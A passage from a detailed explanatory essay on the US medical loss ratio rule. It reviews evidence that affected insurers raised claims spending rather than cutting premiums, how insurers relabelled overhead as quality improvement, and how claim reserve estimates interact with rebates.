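Harrington's point about chance, that insurers must refund good years but can't recover bad ones, gives them a separate reason to raise premiums.

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums, has $17 million in overhead, and is equally likely to pay $75 million or $85 million in claims. Without the 80 percent rule, it makes $8 million in a good year and loses $2 million in a bad one, for an average profit of $3 million. If the rule applies to each year separately, the insurer pays a $5 million rebate in the good year and makes $3 million. It still loses $2 million in the bad year, so its average profit falls to $0.5 million.

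To get back to an average of $3 million, the insurer would have to charge about $104.2 million, then refund $8.3 million in good years and nothing in bad years. Customers would still pay $100 million on average, but they would pay more up front and bear some of the risk they bought insurance to avoid. The three-year average reduces this effect when good and bad years fall in the same window.

The allowance for small insurers was meant to remove only part of the problem. Actuaries simulated how much loss ratios vary by chance, and the state commissioners chose an allowance under which an insurer aiming for exactly 80 percent would still owe a rebate about one year in four, though they could have chosen one year in ten. The simulations also assumed that insurers know the odds of different claims when they set their prices, but insurers have to forecast those odds. Harrington found that ratios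 in the individual market from 2001 to 2010 varied considerably more than the allowances implied.

The same asymmetry discourages risky attempts to make care cheaper. When an insurer near the threshold pays for a new way of coordinating treatment, it bears the loss if the project fails but passes much of the saving to customers as rebates if it succeeds. Harrington therefore expects insurers to forgo some of these investments, including some that would have saved a great deal of money.

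## Did premiums fall, or did spending on claims rise?

Spending on claims rose among the insurers that had to change, and their premiums probably fell little, if at all. The main evidence is *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019). The published version reports that claims rose 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, with no effect on premiums. Several earlier studies were more favourable to the rule, but they had only one year of data from before it took effect.

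### How the study compared insurers

Premiums and claims go up in most years, so a before-and-after comparison can't show what the rule did. Cicala and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose claims per customer rise 12 percent at insurers that the rule forces to change and 5 percent at insurers that already comply. If claims would have risen at the same rate in both groups without the rule, the rule accounts for the 7-percentage-point gap.

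The data are the annual accounts that insurers filed with the state commissioners' association from 2005 to 2013. A company counts as a separate insurer in each state and market, as it does under the rule. The economists left out insurers with fewer than 1,000 customers and those in California, where most insurers report to the state instead. Their sample has 184 insurers in the individual market.

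They then had to work out which insurers would have fallen short without the rule. They used each insurer's average ratio from 2006 to 2010, because insurers were already responding to the rule from 2011 onwards. They counted an insurer as affected if its average was below its threshold. Averaging over five years makes it less likely that a single unusual year puts an insurer in the wrong group.

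In the individual market, affected insurers had spent 71 percent of premiums on claims, while other insurers had spent 87 percent. The affected insurers charged about 10 percent less ($2,329 per person a year against $2,589) but paid out 27 percent less in claims ($1,645 against $2,259).

Such differences don't spoil the comparison, because the method looks only at changes. A difference in trend would spoil it, and there was one. Claims and premiums at the affected insurers had been drifting down relative to the others for years. The economists therefore estimated an equation that allows for the drift. In words:

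**Outcome = insurer effect + year effect + earlier drift of affected insurers + τ (affected insurers after 2010 only)**

The outcome is the ratio, claims per customer, or premiums per customer. The insurer effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. The remaining term, τ, measures how far affected insurers departed from their expected path once the rule began.

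### The individual market

The table gives the estimated change at affected insurers, relative to that path.

| | Claims as a share of premiums | Claims per customer | Premiums per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | +6.6 points | +4.8% | −3.6% |
| 2012 | +8.2 points | +9.5% | −1.0% |
| 2013 | +9.4 points | +11.2% | −0.8% |
| Single estimate for all three years | +7.3 points | +6.8% | −2.5% |

(The last row is not the average of the others, because the economists estimated it separately and the allowance for drift comes out differently.)

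Affected insurers had been 8 points short of the minimum ratio on average, and the ratio rose by roughly that much. The share of people in this market whose insurers spent less than 80 percent of premiums on claims fell from 52 percent in 2010 to 30 percent in 2013.

In 2011, lower premiums made up about two-fifths of the adjustment (3.6 percent, compared with 4.8 percent from higher claims). By 2013, they made up less than a tenth.

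The margins of error are wide. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in spending on claims runs from about 1 to 13 percent, and the one for premiums runs from a 7 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. So the study did not detect a fall in premiums, but it can't rule out a modest one.

A second version of the analysis uses how far each insurer was below the threshold, instead of just whether it was below. For each point of distance, the ratio rose by 0.7 points and claims by 0.7 percent. In this version, premiums fell by a statistically significant 0.45 percent per point in the first year. The effect then shrank to about 0.2 percent in 2012 and 2013, too small to distinguish from zero. An insurer that started 8 points short would have had premiums 3.6 percent lower in 2011 but only 1.6 percent lower in 2013, while its claims would have been 3.3 percent higher in 2011 and 8.1 percent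 higher in 2013.

Cicala and colleagues suggest that insurers may have cut premiums first because that was easier to do quickly. Given more time, they could let claims rise and raise premiums back to whatever customers would pay.

In this version, the fall in premiums averaged over the three years is also statistically significant, so the published summary's statement that premiums were "unaffected" is a little too strong. But the fall disappears when the economists compare insurers only with others in the same state and year, and also when they give small insurers the same weight as large ones. In the simpler version of the analysis, the same two tests roughly double the increase in claims, to about 15 percent.

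The premium result also depends on the allowance for drift. Without it, affected insurers' premiums fell relative to other insurers' between 2010 and the years after 2011, but the economists say they can't tell whether the rule caused this or an earlier trend continued. Spending on claims is easier to interpret because it had been falling relative to other insurers' spending, then jumped in 2011 and kept rising.

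### The group market

The evidence on employers' insurance is much weaker. Accounts from before 2011 combine small and large employers, so they can hide an insurer that was well below one threshold and above the other. Affected insurers in this market also needed smaller increases to comply, since they already spent 80 percent of premiums on claims.

Cicala and colleagues estimate that insurers' medical loss ratio rose 1.5 percentage points, claims rose 1.9 percent and premiums rose 0.3 percent. Only the change in the ratio is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimates for 2013 alone are larger, at 6.9 percent for claims and 4.3 percent for premiums, but their margins of error are even larger. The 2 percent increase in claims reported in the study's summary is therefore a best guess.

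### What did the extra claims pay for?

In the individual market, a 7 percent increase on $1,645 of claims is about $115 per person a year. The money could have paid for care for sicker customers, more generous coverage, or higher prices and unnecessary treatment that insurers had stopped trying to prevent.

Sicker customers are the least likely explanation. Affected insurers may have gained some customers after 2010. The best estimate is a 7 percent increase, though the data are consistent with one as large as about 20 percent. Suppose an insurer had 100 customers who cost $100 each, and it now has 120 who cost an average of $107. Its total claims have risen from $10,000 to $12,840. If the original customers still cost $100 each, the 20 newcomers cost an average of $142, or 42 percent more. With growth of only 7 percent, the newcomers would have to cost about twice as much as the original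 customers. But many of the people joining at the time were customers' children, whom the Act allowed to stay on a parent's plan until age 26, and young adults tend to be cheap to insure.

This calculation assumes the original customers stayed. An insurer could also end up with sicker customers without growing, if healthy people left and ill people replaced them. Cicala and colleagues mention that an insurer might raise its ratio by doing less to avoid expensive customers, but they did not measure this.

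More generous coverage would raise claims even if nobody received more care. If a doctor's visit costs $100 and the insurer's share rises from $70 to $75, the insurer's claims rise 7 percent and the patient saves $5. Marone says in the American Economic Association's *Capping health insurers' profit margins* (2019), an article about the study, that claims rose so much that "in all likelihood" part of the increase lowered customers' out-of-pocket costs.

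The evidence for weaker cost control is indirect. Administrative costs at affected insurers fell by about 14 percent relative to the others, which is what the theory of cost padding predicts if insurers cut the staff who hold down claims. But an insurer that cut its advertising would show the same fall. These figures also start only in 2010, so the economists could not allow for earlier trends, and most of the fall had disappeared by 2013. (In dollars, the fall was too small for relabelling alone to explain the rise in claims.)

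Interviews give some direct support. Two of the seven insurers that GAO spoke to in 2011 said they were doing less to control costs, or planning to, because the activities involved didn't count towards the ratio. One said it might spend less on reviewing treatment after patients had received it, and the other was paying less attention to approving hospital stays in advance.

Industry totals don't show a general cut in cost-containment spending, however. In GAO's figures for all insurers, this spending rose from 7.6 percent of non-claims costs in 2011 to 8.4 percent in 2012, or from about 0.73 to 0.78 percent of premiums. But there is no figure for 2010, and the totals include the many insurers that were never below the threshold. An insurer can also bargain less hard with hospitals without employing fewer negotiators.

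Cicala and colleagues had no data on deductibles or other charges to patients, so they could not divide the $115 between better coverage and weaker cost control. If the money went to lower deductibles, customers got more for roughly the same premium. If it went to higher prices for the same treatment, customers gained nothing, and those who pay a percentage of each bill were worse off. Better coverage also has a drawback, because people use more care when insurance pays for more of it, and some of that care is worth less to them than it costs.

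### Limits of the comparison

The study measures how affected insurers changed relative to other insurers, so it can't detect an effect that the rule had on all of them. If affected insurers cut their premiums and competitors matched the cuts, premiums would fall equally in both groups and the comparison would show no effect.

The economists looked for such side effects among unaffected insurers. Ratios rose 2.6 points more for those with an affected rival in the same state than for those without one. The difference is not statistically significant, but if it is real, the main estimate of the change in the ratio is too low.

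Other parts of the Affordable Care Act took effect at almost the same time. From late 2010 or early 2011, insurers had to stop setting lifetime limits on coverage and had to pay the full cost of some preventive care, such as mammograms. These changes would raise claims most at insurers with the least generous coverage, which may often have been the ones with low ratios. The economists' count of new customers doesn't address this problem. But insurers would normally raise premiums to try to recover the cost of new benefits, and premiums at the affected insurers didn't rise relative to the others. The new benefits therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole increase in claims.

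The mistaken footnote about nonprofit insurers matters little. Because Cicala and colleagues believed that nonprofits were exempt, they put all of them in the comparison group, even those with low ratios. Some of these nonprofits were under pressure to raise their ratios, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. When they dropped every nonprofit from the analysis, the estimated increase in claims rose from 6.8 to 7.9 percent, and premiums still showed no clear change.

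Another error probably also biases the estimates towards zero. The older accounts don't record quality improvement expenses or the taxes that insurers may subtract, so the study counts as affected some insurers that would have passed the federal test and had no need to change.

### The early evaluations

The more favourable studies mostly looked at overhead. McCue and Hall (2012), in *Insurers' Responses to Regulation of Medical Loss Ratios*, compared insurers' accounts for 2010 and 2011. They included only insurers that reported in both years: 1,219 in the individual market, 804 in the small-group market and 750 in the large-group market.

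| Change from 2010 to 2011 | Individual | Small-group | Large-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative costs | −$209m | −$190m | −$785m |
| Profits | −$351m | +$226m | +$959m |
| Total overhead | −$560m | +$36m | +$174m |
| Medical loss ratio | 80.8% to 84.1% | 83.6%, unchanged | 89.1% to 89.2% |

In the two group markets, insurers cut their administrative costs but kept the savings as profit. The paper concluded that only customers in the individual market had clearly benefited, because insurers there had limited premium increases.

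That conclusion depends on why claims rose. The accounts imply that premiums per person in the individual market rose about 4 percent in 2011, while spending on care and quality rose about 8 percent. Like the official savings estimate, McCue and Hall take the growth in medical spending as given, and they put the general rise in medical costs that year at 7.3 percent. If the rule caused part of the growth, as the later study suggests, the saving is smaller or doesn't exist. A comparison of two years with no group of unaffected insurers can't show whether it did, and McCue and Hall call the comparison an uncontrolled natural experiment.

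Lower overhead doesn't always mean greater efficiency, either. According to McCue and Hall's figures, overhead in the individual market fell from 15.1 percent of premiums in 2011 to 13.1 percent in 2013. Insurers' losses grew from 1.4 to 3.8 percent of premiums over the same period, which more than accounts for the fall. Brokers' commissions fell from 4.8 to 4.2 percent, but other administrative costs rose from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

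Insurers said they were cutting commissions more often than any other cost. Almost all of the seven insurers that GAO interviewed in 2011 had reduced commissions or planned to, and two said this had made their premiums lower than they would otherwise have been. This fits the small first-year fall in premiums that Cicala and colleagues found. By 2014 the link between the rule and commissions looked weaker. Four of the eight insurers in GAO's second round of interviews had recently changed what they paid brokers, but only one called the rule a primary reason.

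The sums were also small. McCue and Hall's data show that commissions across all three markets fell from $8.7 billion in 2011 to $8.3 billion in 2013, or from 2.9 to 2.7 percent of premiums. This comparison misses any cuts that insurers made before or during 2011, and at least one insurer had started cutting in late 2010. Even so, customers would find it hard to notice a saving of 0.2 percent of premiums.

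Some critics of the rule had expected insurers to leave the market, which could have raised premiums by reducing competition. The number of insurers with at least 1,000 customers fell between 2011 and 2013, by 13 percent in the individual market and 9 percent in the small-group market. McCue and Hall attribute this mainly to a decade of mergers and departures by small companies. One insurer told GAO in 2011 that it had left one state's individual market partly because of the rule, but all eight interviewed for the 2014 report said the rule had not affected such decisions.

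### Why one year of earlier data is not enough

Two other early studies looked at whether low-ratio insurers changed more than the rest. *How Has the Affordable Care Act's Medical Loss Ratio Regulation Affected Insurer Behavior?* (Abraham, Karaca-Mandic and Simon, 2014) found that the share of individual-market insurers at or above the minimum rose from 44.3 percent in 2010 to 63.2 percent in 2011. Among small-group insurers, it stayed at about 75 percent. Individual-market insurers that had been more than 10 points below the minimum had the largest increases in their ratios.

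The second study, by Clemans-Cope, Garrett and Wissoker at the Urban Institute (2015), is subtitled *Increased Efficiency and Value to Consumers*. It also related insurers' later results to their 2010 ratios, using data up to 2012. According to Cicala and colleagues, this early research found that ratios had risen, particularly in the individual market and at for-profit insurers.

With this design, chance variation in an insurer's ratio can look like an effect of the rule. An insurer that normally spends 82 percent of premiums on claims might have spent only 70 percent in 2010 because few of its customers fell ill, then returned to 82 percent in 2011. A study that starts in 2010 would record a 12-point improvement under the new rule, even though the insurer had changed nothing. This effect, called regression to the mean, is strongest among the insurers that were furthest below the threshold.

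Swings of this kind were common. GAO found that from 2006 to 2009, before the rule existed, 70 percent of individual-market insurers saw their ratios change by more than 5 points a year on average, and almost 12 percent of them averaged changes of more than 20 points. The average for the whole market also rose, from 81.2 percent in 2008 to 84.7 percent in 2009. This was slightly more than the 3.3-point increase McCue and Hall found in the rule's first year, although GAO used the older formula and gave every insurer equal weight.

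But chance doesn't seem to explain most of the change. When Cicala and colleagues sorted insurers by their 2010 ratios alone, while keeping the earlier years in the analysis, they still found that ratios rose by 8.2 points and claims by 6.7 percent. The years before 2010 are more useful for revealing trends. Without them, a researcher would not know that premiums at affected insurers were already drifting down relative to those at other insurers, and might attribute all of the later difference to the rule.

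The early studies also conflict less than their tone suggests with the finding that spending on claims rose. Abraham and colleagues found that the insurers furthest below the minimum had raised their ratios through higher claims and lower administrative costs. They warned that first-year responses might not be typical, because insurers did not see the final regulations until late 2010 and had little time to do anything but pay rebates.

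### Evidence from after 2014

Cicala and colleagues ended their analysis at 2013 because the Act's main reforms changed the individual market completely the following year. The threshold hardly mattered in that market at first, because insurers had set their prices too low. In 2014 they spent an average of 92 percent of premiums on care and quality, according to an Urban Institute study reported in HealthLeaders (Commins 2015, *Medical Loss Ratios Tighten Under PPACA*). The Commonwealth Fund (2019), a health-policy foundation, also found that the limit on profits and overhead rarely applied in the Act's early years.

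Later research has generally supported the finding about claims. Zhao cites a 2020 study by Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, which found that ratios had risen markedly since 2011, mainly because insurers spent more on claims, and that lower premiums contributed little.

Zhao tried to measure the effect on the exchanges. These markets did not exist before the rule, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. Zhao built a model of the market and fitted it to data from 2014 to 2017 for the states that used the federal exchange. The first part of the model estimates how people choose between plans, given their premiums, deductibles and other features. In the second, insurers bargain with hospitals and doctors over prices and then set premiums, subject to the minimum ratio. Zhao could not observe the negotiated prices and used the model to infer them. The fitted model let Zhao simulate the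 same market under different rules.

In the simulations, the rule makes insurance more affordable and covers more people, as Congress intended, if the prices of medical services stay fixed. When insurers and hospitals can renegotiate those prices, they rise, along with premiums and patients' out-of-pocket costs, while insurers' profits stay about the same. Zhao concludes that the rule made consumers worse off. In another simulation, a public insurance plan with an 80 percent ratio replaces the rule for private insurers, and prices fall.

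This result is more negative than that of Cicala and colleagues, who found no increase in premiums in the individual market. It is also less certain, because it depends on how well the model describes the way insurers bargain. The period studied includes the years of underpricing, when the average ratio was far above the threshold. The rule could still have affected insurers that were doing better than average, but a stronger test would use data from 2018, when premiums had jumped and many more insurers had a reason to let claims rise.

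## How far did insurers relabel administrative costs as quality improvement?

Federal examiners have repeatedly found insurers reporting overhead as quality improvement. The sums are small compared with premiums, because insurers report spending less than 1 percent of premiums on quality improvement in total. But an insurer just below the threshold can avoid much of its rebate this way.

### Why quality improvement counts

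A ratio based only on claims would penalise an insurer that pays nurses to phone people with diabetes and check that they are taking their medicine. The calls would add to its overhead and, if they worked, reduce its claims. Counting the nurses' salaries alongside claims removes part of the penalty.

Deciding what else should count was difficult. Many consumer groups wanted to exclude anything that insurers had not shown to improve care, and some wanted the evidence in advance. Insurers objected that no such evidence would exist for new ideas. As a compromise, the department's rule, published in the Federal Register (2010), does not require insurers to prove in advance that an activity works, but they must be able to show measurable results afterwards.

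The department adopted the state commissioners' definition of quality improvement almost unchanged. To count, an activity must aim at better health outcomes, fewer repeat hospital stays, safer care or healthier habits, or use health information technology for such purposes. It must also benefit the insurer's customers and rest on medical evidence or accepted practice. The definition excludes marketing, checking doctors' credentials and anything designed primarily to control costs. There is no limit on how much an insurer may report as quality improvement.

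The hardest activities to classify were partly about health and partly about running an insurance company. The table combines the 2010 decisions with the current regulation, the eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*.

| Activity | What counts | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse hotlines | Advice that meets the definition of quality improvement | Answering non-clinical questions |
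| Reviewing treatment | Review beforehand, if it helps patients get the right care | Review during or after treatment |
| Wellness schemes | Health coaching, and the rewards themselves | The cost of administering rewards |
| Fighting fraud | Spending up to the amount recovered | Other fraud prevention |
| New billing codes | The switch to new codes from 2012, up to 0.3 percent of premiums | Maintaining the codes or the claims system |

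A nurse on a hotline may discuss a child's fever on one call and a lost membership card on the next, so the insurer has to estimate how much of the cost to count as quality improvement. Many programmes also have two purposes. The calls to people with diabetes may improve their health and save the insurer money. They qualify as long as saving money isn't the main aim, which an outsider can't easily check.

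When an insurer recovers money from a dishonest clinic, its claims fall, and so does its medical loss ratio. The department therefore let insurers count what they spend on recovering fraudulent payments, up to the amount they recover. An insurer that spends $1 million and recovers $3 million can count the full $1 million, but if it recovers only $400,000, it can count only $400,000. An insurer that stops a false bill before paying it gets no credit, because it has recovered nothing.

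The billing codes describe patients' illnesses and treatments. Insurers had to upgrade their systems for ICD-10, a more detailed set of codes that could also provide better data for improving care. The state commissioners excluded the cost from quality improvement, and the department at first agreed but asked for comments. It later allowed the limited credit shown in the table, but only until the new codes became compulsory.

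The 2010 rule also let insurers divide shared costs between categories by any generally accepted accounting method, such as in proportion to salaries. This made it easier to count rent and other overhead as quality improvement.

### WellPoint's accounting change

WellPoint, one of the largest American insurers, began relabelling before any of these definitions existed. In March 2010, the month the Affordable Care Act became law, it told investors it was reclassifying several administrative expenses as medical benefits. The expenses were its nurse hotline, its "clinical health policy" work, and its health and wellness programmes, including disease management and medical management. WellPoint expected the change to raise its 2010 loss ratio by 1.7 percentage points.

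The Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementing Health Insurance Reform* (2010), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, says that WellPoint had reclassified more than half a billion dollars of administrative expenses as medical. A footnote dates WellPoint's announcement to 2009, but IBJ's *Rockefeller*, a news story about the report, dates it to March 2010. The staff calculated the half-billion figure by multiplying 1.7 percent by the "more than $30 billion" in premiums that WellPoint expected from its commercial customers that year, which gives at least $510 million.

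The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the premium figure. The report's own table shows only $24.9 billion in WellPoint premiums for 2009, which would make the total about $424 million. But that table leaves out WellPoint's large California subsidiary, so half a billion is plausible.

Some of the spending WellPoint reclassified, such as disease management, later qualified as quality improvement under the federal definition, so the figure does not measure how much the company took from its customers. Some of the medical management probably did not qualify, because the definition excludes reviewing treatment during or after a hospital stay. WellPoint responded that it would work with federal and industry officials to meet the new law's requirements, according to KFF Health News' *Sen. Rockefeller Casts ‘A Watchful Eye’ On Insurers’ Accounting Practices*.

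Relabelling also saves an insurer money only if its ratio is below the required minimum. WellPoint's subsidiary in Maine had spent 95.2 percent of individual-market premiums on claims in 2009, so it had nothing to gain. Its New Hampshire subsidiary had spent 62.9 percent, and under the coming rule, relabelling costs equal to 1 percent of premiums could reduce its rebate by about the same amount.

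Relabeling is tempting because it lets an insurer avoid a rebate without spending more on care. The hypothetical insurer with $100 million in premiums, which owed a rebate of about $2 million, could avoid it by reporting $2 million of existing overhead as quality improvement.

| | Original accounts | $2m more spent on care | $2m of overhead relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | $73m | $75m | $73m |
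| Reported quality improvement | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| Ratio | 77.9% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Rebate | $2m | none | none |
| Actually left for administration and profit | $19m | $19m | $21m |

Relabelling leaves the insurer $2 million better off than if it paid the rebate or spent more on care. Patients get no additional treatment, and customers lose their rebate.

### What federal examiners found

CMS began examining insurers' loss-ratio reports in 2015, starting with those for 2013. According to *MLR Examinations*, CMS looks for obvious errors in the reports and selects some insurers for a full examination, checking each part of their reports against company records. The page lists 28 examination reports for 2013, 16 for 2014 and 14 for 2017, so most insurers do not undergo a full examination in a given year.

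When the department tightened the definition of quality improvement spending, it described in the Federal Register (2022) what insurers had been counting. Some insurers counted only direct costs, such as the salaries of the people doing the work. Others added part of their spending on offices, computer systems, marketing, lobbying and the parent company's overhead. Some included the profits of outside firms they had hired to run the programmes. Some also counted the cost of calculating and reporting their quality improvement expenses.

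Suppose 3 percent of an insurer's staff work on quality improvement, and the insurer therefore counts 3 percent of its rent, legal costs and executive salaries as quality improvement too. It would have paid nearly all of those costs anyway. Many insurers couldn't accurately determine how much of a shared cost belonged to quality improvement, and the department found that they often divided such costs arbitrarily and without adequate records. Davenport's article for Georgetown University, *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*, also lists travel and entertainment among the costs that insurers had included.

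In the cases examiners had seen, indirect costs inflated quality improvement expenses by 33 to 50 percent. An insurer with $1 million in direct costs would have reported $1.33 million to $1.5 million in quality improvement expenses.

The examiners also found payments that insurers had labelled as "incentives" or "bonuses" for doctors and hospitals but were unrelated to the quality of care. Some insurers made these payments whenever their ratio fell below the threshold, and some of the money went to parent companies that provided no care. The insurers counted the payments as claims, which Davenport reports inflated claims by 30 to 40 percent in some cases.

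Relabelled overhead is often a small part of what an examination finds. CMS's *Report on the Medical Loss Ratio Examination* (2025) covers the 2019 accounts of Tufts Associated Health Maintenance Organization, a nonprofit insurer in Massachusetts. The corrections added $3.6 million to the $11.5 million in rebates that Tufts had already paid. Most of the increase came from errors in claims, such as miscalculated drug costs. Tufts had wrongly reported only about $130,000 of credential checks as quality improvement over the three years in the calculation. It had also reported $11.1 million of genuine quality improvement as claims, but this did not change the numerator, which includes both.

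In another examination, CMS told HMO Louisiana to make sure the quality improvement expenses in its 2014 report met the definition and had adequate support, though the report's errors did not affect rebates. Network Health Plan's 2017 report had errors that changed its rebates, and the items CMS required the company to correct included quality improvement.

Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, provides similar evidence. Many states run it through private insurers, and the accounting firm Myers and Stauffer (2023) audited one such plan, run by Amerigroup in Iowa. The auditors reduced the plan's reported quality improvement expenses from $55.4 million to $47.8 million, or 14 percent. The plan still passed the state's 89 percent threshold, and the auditors increased its reported claims by much more than they cut from quality improvement.

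Corrections take years to reach customers. Tufts's examination report appeared in July 2025, more than five years after the end of the coverage year it examined. Anthem's *2021 Incremental MLR Premium Rebates to Mail in March 2026* announced extra payments for some 2021 policies in New Hampshire, Colorado and California after examinations found "minor discrepancies". Ordinary rebates for 2021 were due by the end of September 2022, so these customers waited about three and a half years longer for the rest. Anthem doesn't say whether the discrepancies involved quality improvement. (The same round of payments included rebates for 2018 and 2019 that had a different cause, federal subsidies that arrived after Anthem had paid the original rebates.)

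### From a flat allowance to direct costs

One way to prevent relabelling is to give insurers a fixed credit for quality improvement, whatever they spend. Starting with reports for 2017, the department let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums instead of adding up their actual costs. It argued that tracking the costs took a lot of work and revealed little, because average reported spending had been about 0.7 percent in 2011 and 0.8 percent in every year from 2012 to 2015.

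The flat allowance made false accounting unnecessary, but it gave insurers the same credit even if they did nothing to improve quality. An insurer that spent only 0.2 percent could claim another 0.6 percent that it had not spent. Because the allowance was optional, insurers that spent more than 0.8 percent could still report the full amount they spent.

The City of Columbus and others sued, arguing that the allowance in effect lowered the 80 percent threshold to 79.2 percent without following the procedure Congress had set for changing it. In March 2021, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2021) struck the allowance down. The statute requires insurers to report what they "expend" on quality improvement, which the court held to mean money actually paid out. The court accepted the department's evidence that spending was low and steady, but said an average from earlier years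 could not replace an insurer's own figure. Insurers had to itemise their spending again, starting with their 2020 reports.

Itemising also brought back the problem of shared costs. In 2022 the department limited the category to costs "directly related" to quality improvement. An employee's salary and benefits count only for the share of time spent on quality work. Software designed mainly to measure the quality of care counts, but an ordinary software licence doesn't, even if an employee uses it partly for quality work. The department also excludes rent, executives' salaries, wall art, and company parties and retreats.

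Some commenters asked to count a proportionate share of the cost of offices and computers, since employees need them to do quality work. The department replied that insurers would need the buildings and equipment anyway. This argument is convincing for a company with a few quality staff but less so for one with a large department, which may have rented a floor for it. The new definition therefore leaves out some genuine costs, but it is easier to check.

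Vendors' profits were also contentious. If an insurer hires a company to coach people with diabetes, it can count the company's direct costs but not its profit or overhead. The department reasoned that the vendor is doing the insurer's job, and an insurer can't count its own profit as quality improvement. A doctor's profit on treating the same patients does count, because it is part of the price of the claim. (This difference becomes important when the insurer owns the doctor's practice.)

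The limit took effect with the 2021 reports, but the department said that until the 2022 reports it would not penalise insurers that made good-faith efforts to comply. The same rule let insurers count bonuses to doctors and hospitals as claims only if the bonuses depended on clear clinical or quality standards.

A similar limit now applies to Medicaid plans and gives them a stronger incentive to keep good records. In Myers and Stauffer's summary, if a plan can't separate its overhead from its quality improvement expenses, the state should disallow all of the quality improvement expenses. In its *Ohio Medicaid Managed Care Medical Loss Ratio Audit* (2025), CMS also told Ohio to give its plans clearer instructions about which quality expenses they could include.

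The category has widened for Medicare plans. Their full credit for fighting fraud dates from a rule for the 2019 contract year, according to CMS's *Medical Loss Ratio (MLR) Data Form Filing Instructions* for 2023. The credit helps plans that stop false bills before paying them, because preventing fraud lowers claims and would otherwise lower the ratio. But it also raised the ratios of plans that already had fraud departments, without improving care.

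### How much difference could it make?

The department estimated that insurers would pay an extra $49.8 million a year in rebates, or charge that much less in premiums, once they stopped counting indirect costs as quality improvement. It did not know how many insurers did this. Based on how often examiners had found problems with quality improvement expenses, it assumed that half of insurers had inflated them by 41.5 percent, the midpoint of the range examiners had seen, and applied this assumption to the 2019 accounts. The estimate is about 2 percent of the $2.5 billion in rebates that insurers paid for that year.

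At this rate, about $290,000 of the $1 million that the $100 million insurer reported as quality improvement would be indirect costs. Removing them would lower its ratio from 77.9 to 77.6 percent and raise its rebate from about $2 million to $2.3 million. To eliminate the rebate by relabelling, the insurer would have to report $3 million of quality improvement, or 3 percent of premiums, which would stand out against the average of 0.8 percent.

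The national average also suggests that insurers relabeled less than some had feared in 2010. An analyst at the investment firm Oppenheimer had considered a scenario in which insurers moved 5 percent of premiums from administrative to medical costs. For 2011, insurers reported only 0.7 percent of premiums as quality improvement in total, less than half the share that WellPoint had expected to reclassify. The federal definition may have excluded much of what WellPoint had planned to count.

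But a stable average can hide relabelling. Costs that insurers relabelled before 2011 would already be in the first year's figure, so they would not show up as a later increase. The average also includes insurers well above the threshold, which have no rebate to avoid.

Cicala and colleagues looked for relabeling in the adjustments that turn a simple ratio of claims to premiums into the official one. These adjustments were only about 2 percentage points larger at insurers that would otherwise have owed a rebate, which had the most to gain from relabeling. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the adjustments also include taxes and the allowance for small insurers. They also found that overhead fell by more than quality improvement spending rose, so relabeling can't account for the whole reduction in overhead.

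Even so, 2 points can save an insurer near the threshold a lot of money. The $100 million insurer was 2.1 points short, so 2 extra points would reduce its rebate from about $2 million to about $95,000. At Tufts, corrections of all kinds lowered the large-group ratio by half a point, from 84.9 to 84.4 percent. Because the ratio had been 0.1 points below the threshold, the rebate rose sixfold, from $624,000 to $3.7 million. The affected insurers in the individual market started 8 points short on average, and 2 points would close only a quarter of that average gap.

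These estimates concern where insurers recorded their costs and don't show whether the genuine quality programmes made patients healthier. The main studies of the rule, including those by McCue and Hall and by Cicala and colleagues, use insurers' financial accounts and don't measure health. The ratio doesn't measure health either. A coaching programme that achieves nothing raises an insurer's ratio by more than an equally expensive one that keeps people out of hospital, because the successful programme also reduces claims.

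## Did insurers adjust their estimates to land on the threshold?

Some insurers probably did, but the adjustments were much smaller than the rise in actual claims. An insurer has to report its claims for a year before all the bills have arrived, so part of the figure is an estimate. A high estimate raises its ratio and lowers its rebate, and the insurer doesn't have to pay the difference if the estimate turns out to be too high.

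Under the federal rule (reprinted by J. J. Keller), insurers count as claims the bills for a year's care that they pay by 31 March of the following year, plus a reserve for bills they still expect. The reserve is usually small because health bills arrive quickly. *Do Health Insurers Manage Their Medical Loss Ratios?* (Plummer and Wempe, 2021) found that insurers had already paid an average of 96.6 percent of a year's claims, with a median of 98.5 percent.

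### What an extra $2 million of estimated claims does

The hypothetical insurer with $100 million in premiums has $73 million in claims and owes a rebate of about $2 million. If it is typical, $1 million to $2.5 million of those claims are still unpaid. To add $2 million to its claims, it would have to report a reserve roughly two to three times as large as it should be.

If the ratio covered a single year, this would raise it from 77.9 to 80 percent and eliminate the rebate. The insurer would later correct its estimate, but it would keep the $2 million because the rule doesn't require it to recalculate the old rebate. The correction wouldn't reduce the next year's claims either, because each claim counts toward the year in which the patient received care.

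The three-year average makes overestimating much less effective. Adding $2 million to one year's estimate raises the insurer's three-year ratio only to 78.6 percent, which reduces the rebate to $1.33 million. To eliminate the rebate, the insurer would have to add $6 million, far more than it could justify given its unpaid bills.

Overestimating works better for an insurer that is usually at the threshold and has one low year. The table shows an insurer with the same premiums and taxes. It normally spends $76 million on claims and quality improvement, which is exactly 80 percent, but spends only $74 million in year 3.

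| | Actual spending | Rebate with accurate estimates | Rebate if it overestimates year 3 by $2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | $74m | $0.67m | none |
| Year 4 | $76m | $0.67m | $0.67m |
| Year 5 | $76m | $0.67m | $0.67m |
| Total | | $2m | $1.33m |

The low year counts towards three rebates. The overestimate eliminates the first, but the insurer pays the other two after correcting the figure. If it waited another year to correct it, it would also avoid the second rebate, but by then almost all the bills would have arrived and the estimate would be hard to defend. If the insurer had spent $78 million in year 4, the average would have recovered to 80 percent and only the first rebate would have been due, so the overestimate would have saved it the whole amount.

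Overestimating claims also lowers the profit an insurer reports for the year, until it corrects the figure. Auditors, actuaries and state regulators may question the estimate.

### Two studies of insurers' corrections

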